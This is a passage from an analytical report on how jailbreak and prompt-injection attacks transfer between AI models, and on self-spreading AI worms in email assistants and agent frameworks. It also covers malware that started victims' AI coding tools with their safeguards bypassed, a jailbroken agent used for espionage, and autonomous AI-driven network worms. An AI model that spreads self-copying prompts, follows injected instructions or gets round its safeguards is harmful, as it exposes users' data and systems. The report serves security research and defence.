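| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke a resistant model usually had a good chance of breaking a weaker one, but attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on resistant ones. In the terms used earlier for the three-vector worm, the sets of attacks that work on each model are partly nested. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of many jailbreak methods, found the same asymmetry and warned that access to advanced models puts weaker ones at greater risk.

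Dziemian and colleagues take this to mean that attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Selection probably explains part of it, since an attack that works on the most resistant model is likely to be a strong one. The top row is also based on only 44 attacks. However, its transfer rates of 44% to 81% are about as high as one could expect, because attacks often failed even when rerun on the models they had originally broken. On Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked before worked again.

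About 67 of all the rerun attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but participants had probably made at least 22 of these on Opus itself. Without them, the rate is below 2%. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made transfer look more common. They knew the agent's whole conversation before they attacked, and the organizers had asked providers to switch off any filters outside the model. Real attackers would usually have less information and face more obstacles.

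Old attacks also become somewhat less effective when companies release new models. Of the rerun attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 369 of the 2,679 attacks could have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, too few to explain the gap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organizers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, so rates for models from late 2025 should not be taken as current.

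### Automated attacks on newer models

Automated attacks developed on small open models still transfer to commercial ones, but at widely varying rates. In *JailBound* (2026), researchers developed attacks on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and sent them unchanged to eight other models.

| Target | Company | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 29.5% |
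| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 9B | Google | 43.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 44.4% |
| Yi 6B | 01.AI | 56.3% |

Qwen2.5 7B, a relative of the source model, was no more vulnerable than small models from other companies. This does not fit the simplest version of the similarity argument, but the models also differ in how well they resist attacks in general. A fair test would compare each target's transfer rate with the success rate of attacks made directly on it. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) gives a similar result for five models. It mapped the kinds of prompt on which each model failed and found the greatest overlap between models from Meta and Mistral AI, at 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three models from Anthropic overlapped by only 0.48 to 0.55. This is weaker evidence than a transfer test, because two models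 can fail on the same kind of prompt without falling to the same attack.

*CoFiBreak* (2026) tested attacks that unfold over several messages. The researchers trained an attacking program only on a small Llama model and then replayed its conversations on newer commercial ones. A single attempt worked on 13.2% of harmful requests with Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% with GPT-5-mini and 45.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One strategy dominated the successes on GPT-5-mini, while a different one led on both Claude and Gemini.

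### The case against high transfer

Several of these results favor provider diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried hard to find transferable images and mostly failed. In the late 2025 competition, attacks on the weakest models almost never worked on the strongest, and the organizers published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model. In *CounterSteer*'s replay test, only 7% of attacks transferred at first. This rose to 25.4% in a sample of 256 after the researchers removed two warnings against injected instructions from the scenario. Even a simple defense in the prompt can apparently stop many transferred attacks, at least if nobody has adapted them to it.

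High transfer rates also partly reflect how researchers choose attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, and about 97% of the original attempts had failed. A 50% transfer rate among successful attacks therefore does not mean that half of all attacks work on several models.

Attacks developed on one model often succeed on others at a far higher rate than the plain request does, and the strongest attacks transfer best. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that models from different companies fail independently. Transfer seems to be common but incomplete, and to depend more on the strength of the attack and the resistance of the target than on whether the two models come from different companies.

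### Four providers and repeated attempts

Suppose an organization uses models from four providers, and a given attack succeeds against each one 40% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that one attack breaks all four is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. If the models always fail together, the chance is 40%.

Real models are probably somewhere in between, because some attacks are stronger than others. Suppose half of all attacks are strong and break each model 70% of the time, while the other half are weak and break each model 10% of the time. Each model still breaks 40% of the time on average. Even if the four models fail independently on any particular attack, all four now break together 12% of the time.

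| Outcome of one attack | Independent failures | Strong and weak attacks | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models fall | 2.6% | 12% | 40% |
| Three or more fall | 18% | 33% | 40% |
| At least one falls | 87% | 67% | 40% |

The relevant row depends on how the organization uses the models. If an action needs approval from all four, the attacker must break all four. If each model handles a quarter of the company's email, breaking one may expose that quarter. If the models decide by majority vote, the attacker must break more than one but not all four. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that majority voting among different models reduced the success of attacks on AI systems that judge other models' answers.

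If the attacker can make several independent attempts on each provider's model instead of just one, the chance that a particular model resists all of them falls quickly. After ten attempts it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that the attacker has succeeded against all four models is (1 − 0.6¹⁰)⁴, or about 98%.

| Attempts on each provider | All four fall, independent failures | All four fall, failures always coincide |
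|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 40% |
| 3 | 38% | 78% |
| 5 | 72% | 92% |
| 10 | 98% | 99% |

Full transfer makes total failure about 16 times as likely when the attacker has one attempt, but it hardly matters with ten, because the attacker can then find a separate attack for each provider. This takes little extra work, since an attacker who keeps trying until something works needs an average of 2.5 attempts per model, or ten for all four.

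Results from the 2025 competition suggest that these numbers were realistic for models at the time. A single attack from the organizers' collection made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks raised the share to nearly 100% for most models.

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's strength. *CoFiBreak* gives success rates for both one attempt and ten, which can be used to check this assumption.

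| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts, if independent | Ten attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 76% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 68% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 99.8% | 89.9% |

Some requests are much harder to get past a model than others, so ten attempts on a hard one may all fail. If the three models failed independently, all three would answer about 0.6% of the requests after one attempt and 17% after ten. The true share after ten attempts cannot exceed 35.2%, the rate for GPT-5-mini alone. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker a great deal, though less than in the simple example.

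The example also depends on the 40% success rate. In the late 2025 competition, about one attempt in 200 succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, ten independent attempts would break the model only about 5% of the time. Adding weaker models would do little to prevent all of them from failing, because the attacks that broke Opus usually had a good chance of breaking the others too. An organization that wants at least one model to withstand an attack may therefore gain more from one very resistant model than from three additional providers.

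### Transfer and multi-vector worms

A transferred attack, like the Morris worm's mail attack, uses one exploit against a shared flaw. The counterpart of a multi-vector worm is an attacker with a different attack for each provider.

The competitions produced both shared and model-specific attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests that the models share a flaw. The organizers of both contests also collected thousands of attacks made on particular models, and anyone with that collection could choose a suitable attack for each target. Against such an attacker, the defender needs to make each attack harder to find or limit the number of attempts.

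A worm can try its exploits in turn, but putting several attacks into one prompt is less reliable because the model processes them together. When Zou and colleagues joined three attack strings into one, the success rate rose from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell from 36.1% to 14.4% on PaLM-2. It also fell on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification. An attacker can instead send the attacks separately, for instance in several emails, but each extra email gives the defender another chance to detect them.

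Limits on attempts work only if the failed attempts reach the defender. Many organizations use models that anyone can pay to access, so an attacker can practice on the same model elsewhere and send the victim only an attack that has already worked. The victim's own instructions and filters may still stop it, as the two warnings in the replay test did.

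## AI worm prototypes, incidents and shared components

An attack on an AI model becomes a worm if the model's output carries the attack to another model. Researchers have built several such worms in the laboratory, all of which target the models themselves. In the best-known incident outside the laboratory, malware instead used the victims' AI tools as instruments, and the choice of AI provider mattered much less than it does for worms that target models.

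### Self-copying prompts

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built an early AI worm prototype in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) and named it Morris-II after the 1988 Morris worm. It targeted AI email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before writing an email, such an assistant searches the user's stored correspondence for related messages and gives them to the model as background.

The attacker sends an email containing a self-copying prompt, which combines a jailbreak, an instruction to repeat the prompt in the answer, and an instruction to do harm, such as revealing private information from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the message. If it later retrieves the message while writing to somebody else, the new email may contain another copy, which the next recipient's assistant also stores. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything, but as *Compositional Threat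 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the assistant must store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant used 20 stored emails as background, about one in five replies both leaked data and contained a working copy of the worm. Many of the failures occurred because the assistant didn't retrieve the worm when it seemed unrelated to the email it was answering.

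The first version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) used the same prompt on ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini Pro. The revised version tested one prompt on four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompt worked on all four. After 20 simulated employees had passed it on, its success rate was still about 100% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had fallen to 64% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an average loss of about 2% per step. These tests assumed that the assistant had already retrieved the worm.

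Each chain used a single model, so the experiment did not test whether a copy written by one company's model would infect another company's model. Such a copy probably would have, because the researchers counted only exact copies as successes and the original prompt worked on all four models. Those models are now old, and the prompt may fail on their successors.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, reports that each infected client compromised 20 others within one to three days. That rate comes from a laboratory system the researchers built themselves, so it is weak evidence of how fast a worm would spread through a commercial email service with its own filters.

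Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that looks for input text that reappears in a model's output. It caught every worm in their main tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Like renaming the compiler in 1988, the filter blocks a step the worm needs on every machine, whichever model the user has.

### Worms in groups of agents

Self-copying prompts can also spread among AI agents that work together. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes research by Lee and Tiwari in which one compromised agent infected others through the messages agents normally exchange. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes another prototype, Agent Smith, in which a single image in one agent's memory spread a jailbreak to almost all the agents in simulations of up to a million. Provider diversity might work well against that kind of worm, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that images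 made to jailbreak one model rarely worked on another.

Text is a more flexible vector. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three agent frameworks (software that connects a model to files, tools and messages). Agents on these frameworks keep notes and task lists in files and reread them on a schedule. If a message gets an agent to save the worm in such a file, the agent will read it again on schedule and may send it to others. The worm passed through three agents on each framework. It also passed along a chain of agents that crossed from one framework to another, without adaptation or human help.

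Zha and Wang ran a separate test on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both models complied every time. The researchers concluded that the weakness lay mainly in how the frameworks work, but two small models are weak evidence for that.

*AgentWorm* (2026) found larger differences among five models. On average, 23% of trials failed because the worm did not get into the agent's permanent instructions, and the later step that failed most often differed between models. Once the worm was in the instructions, it survived all five restarts in the test and no agent removed it. In some cases, filters on an agent's tools blocked the harmful action, but the agent still passed the worm on. A company that judged its models only by the harm they did would overlook these agents.

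*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked a worm as it spread between AI assistants through shared files. In the main tests, it infected at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. In larger groups of 30, each assistant infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. However, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of infections.

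Assistants often kept the worm's goal but reworded its copying instruction. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection rate was 0.98 for the goal alone and 0.71 for the complete worm. Rewording can stop a worm, but it could also help one get past a filter that looks for repeated text. Zha and Wang designed worms to keep their meaning when summarized.

#### What a second model would change

Each of the larger groups ran on a single model, but the results allow a rough estimate for a mixed group. Suppose half of the assistants run on a second model. Let R be the number of others that an early infected assistant infects in a uniform group. Let t be the worm's chance of infecting an assistant on the second model, as a share of its chance on the first. If both kinds of assistant spread the worm equally well once infected, the number becomes

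R × (1 + t) / 2

and the outbreak grows only if the result is above 1.

| Relative chance of infecting the second model (t) | R = 1.3 | R = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| 100% | 1.30 | 2.10 |

A second model would stop the slower worm if t were about 50% or less. Even if the second model were immune, the faster worm could still grow slightly, but it could infect at most half of the assistants.

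The formula treats all assistants as equally connected, but the three largest spreaders in *Share-Borne AI Virus* were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Giving the most resistant model to the most widely read assistants would probably reduce spread more than dividing two models evenly among all assistants.

### Malware that used its victims' AI tools

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, on the npm registry. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). The malware looked for access tokens, cryptocurrency wallet data and SSH keys, which let developers sign in to other machines, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub pages.

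The malware also looked for AI command-line tools, which let a developer type instructions to a model that can read files on the computer. According to Snyk, it tried Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q. It started them with settings that bypassed their safeguards and told them to search for sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* calls this a development of "living off the land", the misuse of trusted programs already on a machine. NotPetya had used PsExec and WMI in the same way.

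The malware in this attack arrived through an update that developers trusted, and it was already running before it called any of the models. Choosing one of the three providers over another gave little protection, because the malware could use whichever tool was installed. A model that refused the request might have hindered the search on its own users' computers, but it would not have removed the malware, which could still steal credentials without a model's help.

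Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, wrote that the malicious versions of Nx were available for just over five hours and might have exposed thousands of developers, while The Stack, a technology news site, reported hundreds of downloads. The Nx malware was not a worm, but the following month Shai-Hulud spread automatically through npm packages.

Attackers can also supply their own model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a jailbroken Claude Code performed 80% to 90% of the operations. The victims' choice of AI provider did not matter in that campaign because the attackers had chosen the model.

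### What different models have in common

A company that buys models from four providers may still run all of them through the same supporting software. A gateway library, for example, translates a program's requests into each provider's format and often holds the keys to all the accounts. Serving software runs open models on a company's own computers, so models from different makers may depend on the same program. A tool protocol is a common format for calling outside services such as a calendar or a database. Every model can follow it, which makes it useful but also makes it a monoculture in the sense of the Air Force workshop.

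Suppose a particular attack has an independent 5% chance of working on each of four models. The chance that it works on all four is 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006%. If all four models depend on one gateway that has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing all four is at least 1%, about 1,600 times as high. Adding a model from a fifth provider behind the same gateway would hardly reduce that chance.

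The agent frameworks that Zha and Wang tested give a documented example of a shared weakness. The three frameworks had 31 files or other stores through which outside text could enter an agent's instructions. The researchers withheld the products' names to give their makers time to fix the problem. On one framework, they also tested different permissions:

| Permissions | Worm stays in the agent | Worm spreads |
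|---|---|---|
| All allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Messaging off | Yes | No |
| File writing off | No | Yes |
| Both off | No | No |

These limits worked outside the model, but turning off both functions would make many agents useless. Zha and Wang therefore proposed a narrower rule that stops an agent from rereading a file containing untrusted text while it has permission to take risky actions. This rule, together with limits on changes to the agent's settings and memory, blocked every attack they had demonstrated on that framework.

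Trust between agents was another shared weakness. An infected agent that could only read and write files and send messages passed instructions to an agent that could run commands, which carried them out. This is a trust attack like those on the workshop's enclaves. Giving the two agents different models would help only if the second model rejected the message.

The Nx attack exposed a similar problem with stored credentials. The Stack reports that the stolen keys included ones for GitHub, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. A stolen key works no matter how well the model it gives access to resists jailbreaks. A developer who keeps keys for several providers on one computer can lose them all at once.

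Sometimes the model is the common component. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 academic designs for AI trading systems and found that 12 used OpenAI's GPT-4 family. It recommends using different models and placing limits outside the models. But agents can affect one another through the market without spreading an infection. If one compromised agent sells heavily and the price falls, healthy agents may sell too. Removing compromised agents does not stop this reaction, and a mix of models helps only if they respond differently to the same prices.

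### The cost of another vector

A developer has to find or buy each exploit in an ordinary multi-vector worm before releasing it. Guan and colleagues built a worm that instead used a language model to work out an attack for each computer it found. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which ran several versions of Linux and Windows Server and included simulated smart devices. Each machine had at least one known weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password.

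In 15 seven-day runs, the worm on average identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (about 62%). The paper gives the second result as 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure. However, 23.1 of 33 is 70%, and 73.8% appears to be the ratio of exploited machines to identified vulnerabilities.

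Differences between operating systems did not stop the worm described in Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). Copies crashed on Alpine Linux and Windows Server 2008 because of a faulty check in the worm's own code, but the worm on the attacking machine found the check, removed it and tried again successfully. With a fixed program, the author would have had to foresee the problem or release a new version.

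Diversity still made the attacks harder. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures were due to the model's mistakes in the attack code. Attempts to gain administrator rights from inside a Linux machine succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 34% to 49% for the corresponding attacks on Windows, attacks on web applications and attacks using credentials. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, five attempts per machine would take over about 94% of machines. The worm took over 70% in a week, so repeated attempts evidently failed on some machines.

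The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. The researchers planted flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 on three machines and gave the worm access to public descriptions of them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. NotPetya appeared fifteen weeks after the patch for its exploits, but a worm that reads security notices could exploit new flaws within days.

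With an AI worm, the author no longer has to prepare another exploit to attack a computer with a different flaw. This matters more than the point Guan and colleagues emphasize, that each new infection costs the attacker nothing because the worm runs its model on stolen computers. That was nearly true of older worms as well. For known flaws, not having to prepare each exploit brings the attacker closer to the one in Chen and colleagues' simulation who had every exploit. Adding variants barely reduced the average damage from that attacker.

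To build the first copy, the researchers had to write tools for copying the worm, a library of attack guidance and a system for dividing the model's work into small steps. The worm used an unmodified open model that fits on a single graphics processor, so the companies that sell access to AI models could not have cut off the worm's access to it.

This worm needed known weaknesses, but AI also makes unknown ones easier to find. Anthropic says its Mythos model has uncovered more than 10,000 flaws and made its partners' searches more than ten times as productive, according to Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*. Those partners can repair the flaws they find, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly owners install the repairs, and Conficker's history suggests that many will be slow.

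### Simulated networks and real defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a different part of the work, joining many steps into one attack. Attacking its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

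The Decoder later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate doubled, but completing the second network is a clear advance.

AISI allowed the model up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. An attempt that used them all would cost $1,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The average cost of a completed attack would be about $3,300 at the first success rate and $1,700 at the second. An expert paid $150 an hour would cost $3,000 for the same 20 hours. On these assumptions, the model costs about as much as a person, but an attacker can run many copies at once without recruiting anyone.

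These results are good evidence that a model can combine different weaknesses across several machines, which is much of what a multi-vector attack requires. They are weaker evidence about worms, because the model did not have to copy itself and AISI had given it network access and told it to attack. The network also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had described more realistic defenses as one of the institute's aims.

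Guan and colleagues' network had no active defenses either, and no fully secure machines among the vulnerable ones. These omissions probably matter more for their worm than they would have for NotPetya, which spread through Maersk within minutes, before anyone could react. The AI worm took a week to spread to about 20 machines and made many failed attempts that security staff might have noticed. However, the researchers deliberately left out features that would hide it, so a criminal's version could be harder to detect. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that real networks' inconsistent settings and security tools would make spreading harder than in a laboratory. He expected attackers to use AI first for individual parts of an attack, such as choosing exploits or misusing credentials.

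Differences in memory and processing power among hosts matter more to an AI worm that carries its own model than they did to earlier worms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes tests that Anthropic published on October 12, 2026. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware. But only GLM-5.2, a model of more than a terabyte, could direct the whole copying process across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials. However, the devices had a deliberately open entry point and received a much smaller model instead of GLM-5.2.

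Cheap devices can pool their computing power to run a language model, but the output is slow. Fifteen Android TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports Anthropic's forecast that small models could carry out the complete process by the end of the year.

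Guan and colleagues' design partly avoids this limit because infected devices without a graphics processor send their model queries to infected machines that have one. In the main experiment, a shared pool of processors handled these queries. In a separate test on machines with their own graphics processors, the worm installed its model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. A company with thousands of small devices and a few powerful machines could therefore slow such a worm by protecting the powerful machines, unless the worm could use processors elsewhere.
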